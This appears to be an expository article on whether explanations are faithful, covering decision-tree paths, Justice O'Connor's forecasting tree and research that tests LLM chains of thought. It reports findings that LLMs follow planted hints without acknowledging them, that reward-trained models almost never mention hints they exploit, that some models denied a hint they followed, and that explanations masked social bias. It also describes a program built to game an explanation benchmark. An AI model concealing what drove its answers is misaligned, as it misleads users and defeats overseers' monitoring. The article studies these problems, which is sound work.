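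They also ran two ordinary tree-learning programs, Interpretable AI and ITI, on 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in the Interpretable AI trees, which were limited to six levels of splits, and 46.9% were redundant in the ITI trees. Within the redundant paths, the average share of unnecessary features ranged from 16% to 65%. More than half of all paths therefore had no unnecessary features, but a reader can't tell whether a given path is one of them by looking at that path alone.

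The gap between a path's length and the number of features in its minimal explanations is largest in deep trees. In an ITI tree trained on thyroid data, one path had a length of 40, while its minimal explanations used only five or six features. Some of that gap may come from repetition, because ITI can test the same feature several times on one path.

Removing the redundancy takes polynomial time, with the work growing at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. For the Interpretable AI trees, it took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds to learn the tree. Finding the smallest of the minimal explanations is NP-hard, but still feasible for a tree with four splits.

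### What the full path still records

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means having short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable in themselves. One reply is that a path records what the program computed, which is worth knowing even when some of it was unnecessary. *ReasonX* (2026) takes this approach by reporting the conditions on the path that a case followed. Its only simplification is to merge overlapping tests of the same feature, so that "above 0" and "above 5" become "above 5". It does not look for other paths that would have led to the same prediction.

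A minimal explanation can leave out the path the tree took. In *Grutter*, that path has a single condition, that the ruling below was liberal. But the case also came from the Sixth Circuit and concerned civil rights, and those two facts guarantee a forecast of "reverse" whatever the direction of the ruling. *Grutter* therefore has two minimal explanations, the direction alone and the circuit together with the issue. The second correctly explains why the forecast had to be "reverse" but misdescribes how the tree reached it, because the tree stopped before testing either feature. Izza and colleagues exclude such explanations by allowing only features on the path.

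The second guarantee also explains why miscoding the Sixth Circuit's ruling as conservative left the forecast unchanged. The forecast in *Grutter* would change to "affirm" only if the ruling's direction changed along with either the circuit or the issue.

The path also depends on the particular tree, even among trees that never disagree. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, point out that many different trees can represent the same division of cases, and that most learning programs choose one of them arbitrarily. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, define two trees as *predictively equivalent* if they make the same prediction for every possible input. This is a much stricter requirement than equal accuracy, which is all that the two school dropout trees had in common.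 O'Connor's tree has an equivalent that puts its questions in a different order:

1. Did the case come from one of the four listed circuits? If yes, go to question 4. If no, go to question 2.
2. Is the issue on the list? If yes, reverse. If no, go to question 3.
3. Is the respondent the United States? If yes, reverse. If no, go to question 4.
4. Was the lower court's decision liberal? If yes, reverse. If no, affirm.

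In this version, *Grutter* reaches "reverse" at question 2 without using the direction of the lower court's ruling. The explanation "because the lower court's decision was liberal" is therefore faithful to the published tree but not to this version, even though the two trees give the same forecast in every possible case. Both trees have the same full set of minimal explanations, since that set depends only on the forecasts. Someone who wants to know what would have changed the result therefore needs the minimal explanations, while someone auditing a particular run of the program needs the path.

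If coding errors are independent and each value is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all four values on the Ninth Circuit path are right is 0.81. The forecast holds as long as the circuit and the issue are right, and the chance of that is about 0.90. A reader can therefore start with those two values if only the forecast matters, but has to check all four to confirm that every stated reason is true.

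Missing values work similarly. If the file did not identify the respondent in the Ninth Circuit case, the forecast would still be "reverse", but the path to it would be unknown. If the file did not identify the circuit, either forecast would be possible. McTavish and colleagues found that trees are surprisingly robust to missing values when a program uses the tree's logic instead of requiring an answer to every question.

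### Legal reasons and causes that are not in the tree

A minimal explanation guarantees the tree's forecast, not O'Connor's vote. Contrastive explanations are especially easy to misread this way. "If this case had come from the Second Circuit, the tree would have forecast 'affirm'" is true, but "If this case had come from the Second Circuit, O'Connor would have voted to affirm" is a causal claim about a judge, of the kind that Martin and colleagues warn against. The pattern probably results from how cases were selected, and changing the circuit in one case's record would not reproduce that selection.

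The reasons are not legal ones either. Martin and colleagues call their model "essentially nonlegal", and it did not use even the explanations the Court gave for its past decisions. They acknowledge that the features might reflect legal differences, but only incidentally and very crudely.

The experts in the study relied on quite different information from the tree. In surveys after their forecasts, 64% rated the circuit unimportant, 69.1% the petitioner's identity and 75.5% the respondent's, and they put great weight on the Court's earlier opinions. An explanation of the tree's forecast modeled on how these experts would explain their own is likely to omit features the tree used and add reasons that played no part in its forecast.

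In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the question was whether a statute that let plaintiffs sue in either state or federal court prevented a defendant from moving a case from state to federal court. All three experts correctly forecast a 9–0 affirmance, while the model forecast a 5–4 reversal. A paragraph that justified the model's forecast with a close reading of the statute would address the question before the Court, but its reasoning would be invented.

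This limit comes from the choice of features, so a tree built on different features can include legal reasons. Kastellec's libel tree splits on falsity and actual malice, which are elements of the legal rule, so an explanation that cites them describes the splits the tree actually uses. Martin and colleagues think a statistical model could in principle forecast the legal principles the Court announces, if researchers could reliably code legal arguments across many types of case.

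### Leaves with different records of accuracy

A path does not show how reliable its leaf is, and one leaf can be much less reliable than another. Kastellec's libel tree was right in 86% of cases overall and 94% of cases at the leaf for malice of 5 or less, so it must have been right in only about 78% of cases at its other two leaves. A defendant who reads "not liable, because malice was 5 or less" does not learn about this difference.

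In *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2023) propose reporting a tree's *leaf accuracy*, the share of correct predictions at its worst leaf. In one example, they use data from COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing defendants' risk of re-offending, and train a tree to make its worst leaf as accurate as possible. One leaf predicts that defendants under 23 with up to three prior counts will re-offend within two years. This prediction was correct for 66.8% of the training cases at that leaf and 60% of the test cases.

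On another dataset, two trees had similar overall accuracy, but the worst leaf was right 57.1% of the time in one and 86.5% in the other. Overall accuracy would therefore be a poor guide to how far to trust the forecast at a particular leaf. The same applies to the 70% figure for O'Connor's tree, which is an average over all its leaves.

Nemecek and colleagues describe the explanations from weak leaves as less valid. The published version of their paper, *Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations*, calls them less useful instead. "Useful" is the better word because an unreliable leaf does not make its path any less faithful.

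However, to recover lost accuracy, they optionally add a model at each leaf that can override the leaf's prediction. The path then explains the final prediction faithfully only when the added model agrees with the tree. They report that the two agree in most cases, but a written explanation would have to identify the exceptions.

Shortening an explanation can also make it unclear which accuracy figure applies. The two conditions that guarantee a prediction of "reverse" in the Ninth Circuit case also hold for many cases, including *Grutter*, that reach two other leaves. The relevant figure for the Ninth Circuit case is the accuracy at the leaf it reached, and only the full path identifies that leaf.

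### What a restatement may omit and what it may not add

For the Ninth Circuit case, a faithful short version would be "The tree forecasts reversal because the case comes from outside the Second, Third, D.C. and Federal Circuits and concerns civil rights." This omits two true conditions, but the ones it states still guarantee the forecast. Naming only the Ninth Circuit would also be accurate, but it would hide that most other circuits lead to the same forecast. The short version would mislead only if it were presented as a complete list of the tree's steps.

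Leaving out the wrong conditions is a more serious fault. "Because the ruling was conservative and the respondent is a private employer" also takes two true conditions from the path, but the tree could still predict "affirm" for a Second Circuit case that meets both. Counting conditions would not catch this. *Procedure without Judgment* measures whether the stated features are sufficient separately from padding, the number of stated features beyond the size of the smallest minimal explanation. Anyone scoring a narrated path needs both measures, because the full path is sufficient with a padding of two, while the faulty sentence has no padding but is insufficient.

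The rule for additions is stricter. A restatement of *Grutter*'s path may not cite the Sixth Circuit or civil rights as the tree's reasons, even though both facts are true and together would have guaranteed the forecast. It also may not attribute to the tree a precedent, a motive, or a claim about what causes O'Connor to vote as she does. A writer can still discuss the law if the text makes clear that the tree did not use it. The writer can also include the leaf's past accuracy, when available, as evidence about the forecast's reliability but not as a reason for the forecast.

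## How the faithfulness of an explanation is tested

A reader can check a restatement of Justice O'Connor's tree by rerunning the tree and comparing the path with the text. An LLM that forecasts a case by itself leaves no such path, because its answer comes from billions of arithmetic operations and the reasons it gives are more text generated by the same network. Researchers therefore test those reasons indirectly, by changing the case, the prompt or the chain of thought and measuring how the answer and the explanation change.

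### Why a convincing explanation is not evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will re-offend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A convincing explanation that does not reflect that reasoning may be the worst case, because an unconvincing one would at least have made the judge suspicious.

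Jacovi and Goldberg's rules for testing follow from this distinction. People should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because someone who cannot see the model's process can only rate how convincing the explanation is. The test should not depend on the correct answer, since even a wrong forecast, such as the one in *Grutter*, has a true explanation. Better decisions by people who use the explanations don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, although the highlighted text played no part in producing them.

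Tests can't observe the reasoning process directly, so each one has to assume something about it. One common assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. O'Connor's tree and its reordered equivalent are a counterexample, because they agree on every possible case but follow different paths. Critics can find a counterexample to almost any method, so Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of declaring a method faithful or unfaithful. Most current tests produce a rate or a score.

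### Removing what the explanation cites

Suppose a model reads a brief, forecasts "reverse" and highlights one passage as its reason. If the passage was necessary, the model should become less confident when a researcher deletes it. If the passage was sufficient, the model should stay confident when the researcher deletes everything else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into scores:

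comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)<sub>j</sub> − *m*(*x* without *r*)<sub>j</sub>

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)<sub>j</sub> − *m*(*r*)<sub>j</sub>

Here *x* is the document, *r* is the highlighted text, *j* is the outcome the model predicts from the whole document, and *m*(…)<sub>j</sub> is the probability the model gives *j*. If that probability is 0.70 with the whole document and 0.40 without the highlighted text, comprehensiveness is 0.30. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency score near or below zero.

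A good sufficiency score is much weaker evidence than the sufficiency of a minimal explanation, despite the shared name, because the score comes from comparing a document with only one shortened version of it. *Procedure without Judgment* can use the stricter definition of sufficiency because its models imitate trees.

DeYoung and colleagues used the scores to compare several ways of ranking words by importance. One uses attention, the weights with which a network combines words. Another, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's answers on many altered copies of the text. On film reviews, the attention ranking agreed better with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But LIME's ranking was more faithful when tested by deletion, since removing its top words reduced the network's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129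 for attention and 0.058 for random words.

The method's weakness is that a brief with its key passage cut out is no longer an ordinary brief. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this with a program that detected whether a review was complete. For complete reviews, it returned the original model's prediction and highlights. For cut-down ones, it returned whatever confidence would produce a good score. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. The score for random words was then well above the 0.38 that LIME earned without the program in the same experiment.

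Deleting a passage can change a model's prediction because the remaining text is damaged, rather than because the content is missing. A high score is therefore good evidence only if the model handles cut-down text much as it handles normal text. A low score is also ambiguous, because if two passages make the same point, deleting either one may not change the prediction even though the model relied on both.

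### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose an LLM forecasts "affirm" in *Grutter*. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford law professor expects the Court to reverse, and the LLM now forecasts "reverse" and explains this with a paragraph about equal protection. The professor's opinion changed the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it.

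Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in 2023. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they planted biases, such as an expert's suggested answer, and that LLMs followed these without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

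Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched from its original answer to the suggested one. The main measure is

acknowledgment rate = influenced responses whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced responses.

Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint as something the answer depended on. Across 10,276 influenced responses, the acknowledgment rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the newer study's hints were more explicit, the judge's criterion was broader, and the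 model itself may have changed.

Users often see only the final answer, which mentions hints much less often than the chain of thought does. In a rougher count based on keywords, the 12 models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its chain of thought in 55.4% of these cases, and nowhere in 11.8%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings that some models denied a question contained any hint while their answers followed it.

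These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 responses in three ways. The rate was 74.4% with a keyword search, 82.6% with a keyword search backed by a panel of three LLMs, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the last two by type of hint.

| Hint | Keywords and LLM panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
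|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude was supposed to count only mentions that treat the opinion as a reason for the answer. The choice of method also affects how models rank against each other. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by one method and seventh by the other. A published percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the scoring rule, and comparing percentages from different studies is even riskier.

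The acknowledgment rate measures only how often the LLM mentions the factor that the researcher planted. The LLM might mention the professor every time and still omit that the parties' names affected its forecast. The rate also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

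The test also produces no data when the model ignores the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that the test therefore becomes less useful as models become harder to mislead. In Young's experiments, hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model, so the test still produced data on open-weight models in early 2026.

### Cutting or corrupting the chain of thought

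An LLM's prediction, such as "reverse", may already be determined before it writes a chain of thought supporting it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by stopping the chain early and asking for an answer, inserting mistakes into it, or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, it apparently did not depend on the written reasoning.

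*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts these tests to single answers. For a chain with five steps, the researcher makes five versions, each keeping the steps up to a different point and replacing the rest with "(...)". If the first two steps alone lead to the same answer as the full chain, the test classifies the last three as unfaithful.

Lanham and colleagues found that how much answers depended on the chain of thought varied widely between tasks. The dependence was strongest in AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and LogiQA, a set of logic questions, possibly because the models could hardly do these tasks without writing out the steps. The results also varied with the capability of the model, so a good score on one task is weak evidence about a different task or a stronger model. Surprisingly, answers did not reliably depend most on reasoning in the tasks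 where it improved accuracy most.

If altering the chain of thought changes the LLM's answer, the text affects the result, but the stated reasons may still be incomplete, or the LLM may not have used them as a reader would. An unchanged answer does not prove that the reasons are false. Someone who has multiplied two numbers on paper may also know the product by heart, and would give the same answer without the paper.

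*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tries to make such tests more rigorous, but it ran into the same difficulty. It compares two models, one of them more faithful by an independent criterion. Removing the chain of thought should have shifted the more faithful model's answers more, but it shifted them less. The study therefore relies mainly on a different kind of measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each piece of the text.

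### Comparing stated influences with estimated ones

The tests so far examine one passage, one hint or one chain of thought. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead compare everything an explanation presents as influential with everything that actually changes the answer. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better candidate for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time, citing age, skills and character but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and still never mentioned gender.

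To do this systematically, an auxiliary LLM lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answers each version many times. A concept's *causal effect* is the average change in the model's answers when the concept changes:

CE(*x*, *C*) = average over *c′* of D<sub>KL</sub>(P(*Y* | *x* with *C* = *c′*) ‖ P(*Y* | *x*))

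*x* is the original question, *C* is the concept, *c′* is another value of *C*, and P(*Y* | …) is the distribution of the model's answers. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The *explanation-implied effect*, EE, is the share of explanations, across the original and altered questions, that present the concept as influential. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE over all the concepts in the question. It is 1 if the explanations mention concepts exactly in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to mention the least influential ones.

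One test question describes two men helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined. Its explanations always cited the men's tasks and never their wealth, although the tasks had an effect of 0.03 on its answers and wealth had an effect of 0.64. The faithfulness score for the question was −0.34. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model often chose the man who asked for help. The tasks were as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity alone cannot explain the original refusal. Matton and colleagues suspect safety training that makes models cautious when a question mentions social identity.

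Overall faithfulness scores on 30 bias questions were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. With so few questions, the estimates are very uncertain (GPT-4o's score on the bias questions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86), so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The individual patterns are more informative. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the bias questions, but its explanations also masked social bias most often.

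The estimated effects can also be wrong. The auxiliary LLM sometimes makes mistakes when it rewrites a question, and concepts can be correlated. Changing one concept at a time misses cases where either of two facts would be enough for the answer. Changing either fact alone then has no measurable effect, so an explanation that correctly cites both will score badly.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, come close to comparing stated decision weights with actual ones. They had LLMs choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. From 400 of these problems, presented in several versions, they fitted a logistic regression:

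log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ β<sub>f</sub> *d*<sub>f</sub>

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, *d*<sub>f</sub> is the number of levels by which A is better on attribute *f*, and β<sub>f</sub> is the attribute's estimated weight. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is its "driver". Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.0 and safety has a weight of 0.6. If A is one level better on efficacy and B is two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.0 toward A and safety contributes 1.2 toward B. If the options are otherwise equal, the predicted choice is B and its driver is safety, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

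On new problems, the regression predicted the LLMs' choices 80.4% of the time. But the attribute that an LLM named as most important matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. Freedman and Toni also asked the LLMs to rate how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1. They compared only the top-rated attribute with the driver, not the full set of weights, and the two matched 61.3% of the time.

Some of the mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% of cases in which one attribute clearly contributed more. The regression only estimates what moved the choice, but a further experiment supports it. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the LLM had named an attribute other than the driver. Deleting the driver from the problem changed the choice in 59.2% of them, while deleting the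 named attribute changed it in 36.0%.

### Predicting answers to altered cases

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne and colleagues built their test on this idea. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a slightly different question, and predicts how the first model will answer the new one. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score, *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), is

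NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of its errors, so NSG is 33%. A score of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they lowered the predictor's accuracy.

The altered questions came from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and differed from the original in at most two features. This avoids the strange inputs that deletion tests produce, and changing two features together can reveal interactions that changing one at a time misses. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five models served as predictors, at least three of which were also among the 18. Every tested model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy,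 by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, while the model's explanations reached 35.6%. Results also varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes diagnosis to 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

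One of these dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and hit the men. An explanation counted as highly misleading if all five predictors got the altered case wrong after reading it. By this measure, 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations were highly misleading, as were 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 15.1% of the smallest Qwen model's.

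An explanation might also help the predictor simply because it is sensible, even if it contains nothing specific to the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues checked this by substituting explanations from different models that had given the same answer, and these worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack. But most of the predictive value came from information that another competent model could supply.

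This test measures how well a reader can predict the model's answers, not whether the explanation describes the steps that produced them. For *Grutter*, the circuit and the issue would help a reader predict the output of O'Connor's tree on altered cases, although the tree checked neither in the original case. NSG is also an average, so a good score for a model does not show that any particular explanation is faithful.

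### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Zaman and Srivastava dispute it in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), but describe its supporters' position as moderate. According to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues value chains of thought for communication and for monitoring models, but object to relying on them alone because they can be unfaithful. They want further checks that tie the written reasons to what happens inside the model.

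Zaman and Srivastava reply that the evidence for unfaithfulness comes largely from hint tests, which wrongly count an incomplete explanation as false. No short text can report everything a large network computed. A chain of thought that leaves out the hint, such as a professor's opinion, may still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly.

To support this, the researchers ran the hint test on three small LLMs, and it classified at least 80% of the influenced chains of thought as unfaithful. They then replaced each of these chains with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so some of the supposedly unfaithful chains did affect the answer. The judge that decided whether a chain mentioned the hint had a precision of only 36% and a recall of only 31%, but the researchers' conclusions stayed the same when they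 kept only chains that contained no words from the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava sampled up to 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses influenced by the hint would mention it. If *c* of *n* influenced responses mention the hint, this chance is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. For Google's gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, the chance was close to 0.9 when *k* was 16. They take this as a sign that the models often leave the hint out for lack of space.

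That argument is weaker than it looks. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one in 16 would do so 89% of the time, but a user who receives one response would still see no mention 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the curve stayed almost flat for hints in metadata or visual marks, which they would not expect if models mentioned hints at random. But random mentions at a rate close to zero would also produce a nearly flat curve.

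Their strongest evidence comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the influence that a hint has through the chain of thought from the influence it has directly. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer given question *x* and chain of thought *c*, and let *x*<sub>h</sub> and *c*<sub>h</sub> be the question with the hint and the chain that the model wrote after seeing it. Then, averaged over questions,

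direct effect = *p*(*x*<sub>h</sub>, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*<sub>h</sub>) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The indirect effect is the hint's influence on the answer when the model is given only the chain of thought it wrote with the hint present, and not the hint itself. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three tasks, even though the chains did not mention the professor. It was often about as large as the direct effect, but when the hint was metadata that revealed the answer, the direct effect usually dominated.

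These chains of thought therefore did influence the LLM's answers. But an argument written to justify a conclusion can also persuade later readers, including the same LLM. In the *Grutter* example, the paragraph about equal protection might well lead the LLM to forecast "reverse" even without the professor's opinion. A lawyer reading the paragraph would still not learn that the LLM wrote it only after reading what a professor expected.

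## When code runs the tree and the language model writes the explanation

Indirect tests like these are unnecessary when ordinary code runs the tree. The code determines the forecast, so the LLM can only get the explanation wrong. It doesn't matter how the LLM produced the explanation as long as it matches the short record of questions and answers.

### From path to paragraph

Take the Ninth Circuit case again: a conservative ruling in a civil rights dispute, with a private employer as respondent. Explaining its forecast takes four steps:

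1. The code runs Justice O'Connor's tree and stores the path: four questions, four answers and the leaf, "reverse".
2. The code *serialises* the path, which means writing it out as text. One line might read "Circuit: Ninth. One of the four listed? No."
3. The code puts this text into a prompt, along with a description of each feature and instructions about length and style.
4. The LLM returns a paragraph.

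What the code puts in the prompt affects which errors are likely. If the prompt contains the whole tree, the LLM can cite a condition from a branch that the case never entered. If it contains only the path, it doesn't show which of the four answers the forecast needed, and the LLM may drop the wrong ones to save space. The code can reduce both risks by supplying only the path and marking the conditions that belong to the minimal explanation.

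### Early experiments

In *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*, Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the output of a tree that labels network traffic as benign or a threat. The tree had at most four levels of splits and was 98.7% accurate. The prompt described the task and the features and included the whole tree as text. For each split on the path, it added a sentence giving the threshold, the observed value and the mix of classes in the training data. It ended with the predicted label and a request to explain the result in simple terms. For comparison, the researchers wrote a template that produced one sentence per split without an LLM.

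The researchers used a quiz to compare GPT-4's explanations with the template's. A program works out the range of values that keeps a case on its path, then generates a question about whether the outcome would have been the same with another value. For example, an iris flower with petals 0.9 cm wide follows a path that requires a width between 0.8 and 1.75 cm, and the question is whether a width of 0.5 cm would have given the same outcome. Readers answer true, false or unsure. Ten evaluators, half with a background in machine learning and half in security, scored an average of 17.3 out of 25 with GPT-4's explanations and 12.4 with the template's. Guessing between true and false would give about 12.5, so on average the template's readers did no better than chance.

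This quiz tests what readers learn instead of what they like, and a program can generate it for any tree. But the answer key has to come from rerunning the tree, because leaving the path does not always change the forecast. In the Ninth Circuit case, for example, a different respondent would not change it. The quiz also doesn't check the text, so a reader could score well after reading an explanation that gives all four answers correctly but adds a motive the tree doesn't contain. There were also only ten evaluators, and their scores varied widely. Ziems and colleagues add that explanations got worse as trees became deeper and prompts longer.

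In *Exploring Large Language Models Capabilities to Explain Decision Trees*, Serafim, Crescenzi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a tree that sorts irises into three species, setosa, versicolor and virginica, by petal size. One flower had petals 6.3 cm long and 1.8 cm wide. The tree checked that the length was above 2.45 cm, then that the width was above 1.55 cm and above 1.70 cm, and classified the flower as virginica. GPT-3.5 explained that the petals' length and width were both high. The researchers then changed only the label in the prompt, from virginica to versicolor. GPT-3.5 now wrote that the petal width was low, which fit the new label but contradicted the width of 1.8 cm still given in the prompt.

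Two other answers in the study contain errors that the researchers do not mention. One says that petals longer than 2.45 cm and wider than 1.55 cm make a flower virginica, but the tree assigns versicolor to a flower with equally long petals that are 1.6 cm wide. The other cites a petal length above a "split value" of 4.9 cm. The tree has a split at 4.95 cm, but only for petals no wider than 1.55 cm, so this flower never reached it.

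In their preferred version, Serafim and colleagues told the model to use words like "high" and "low" instead of numbers. This keeps the explanation from stating a wrong threshold but also leaves readers unable to check it. For example, a width of 1.6 cm is above one of the tree's thresholds and below the next, so a reader can't tell which threshold "high" refers to.

Serafim later helped develop *MAINLE*, which extends this approach to other kinds of classifier. It fits a small tree to the classifier's behavior around one case, and LLM agents describe that tree in prose. Even a perfect description of the tree may not explain how the classifier made its prediction, because the two may reach their answers differently.

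### Errors in a narrated path

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so these experiments are a poor guide to how often current models make mistakes, but the mistakes are still useful as a checklist. The table applies five of them to the Ninth Circuit case.

| Error | Example | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "The case came from the Fifth Circuit, which is not on the list." | It came from the Ninth Circuit. |
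| Reversed direction | "The tree forecasts reversal even though civil rights cases point toward affirming." | Civil rights leads to "reverse" at question 4. |
| Dropped split | "The tree forecasts reversal because this is a civil rights case." | A conservative civil rights ruling from the Second Circuit leads to "affirm". |
| Invented split | "The tree forecasts reversal because the petitioner made a constitutional argument." | O'Connor's tree has no such question. |
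| Added background reason | "The tree forecasts reversal because O'Connor was wary of large employers." | The tree contains nothing about her attitudes. |

A program can catch a misstated circuit by comparing it with the stored value, and an invented split by looking for it in the list of the tree's questions. A dropped split is an error only if the remaining conditions no longer guarantee the forecast, so the program has to run the tree again with the unmentioned features allowed to take any value. A background reason is the hardest to catch because it may be true. It is an error only when presented as the tree's reason, which depends on the wording of the whole sentence.

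### Scoring a narrated path

Let *P* be the set of conditions on the path and *C* the set of conditions that the text gives as the tree's reasons. A condition in the text matches one on the path only if it has both the right feature and the right answer. Then

precision = |*C* ∩ *P*| ÷ |*C*|

recall = |*C* ∩ *P*| ÷ |*P*|.

Precision falls when the text adds or distorts a reason, and recall falls when it leaves one out. The same formulas work with the minimal explanation in place of *P*. For the Ninth Circuit case, the minimal explanation has two conditions: the circuit is not one of the four listed, and the issue is on the list.

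| Conditions in the text | Precision, path | Recall, path | Precision, minimal | Recall, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four answers | 4/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| Unlisted circuit, civil rights | 2/2 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Conservative ruling, private employer | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0/2 | 0/2 |
| Civil rights, constitutional argument | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An explanation that gives the circuit and the issue is correct and sufficient, but its recall against the path is only 2/4. The sentence about the conservative ruling and the private employer gets the same scores against the path, although its two conditions don't guarantee the forecast. Scoring explanations only against the path would therefore reward long ones and fail to separate a good short one from a bad short one.

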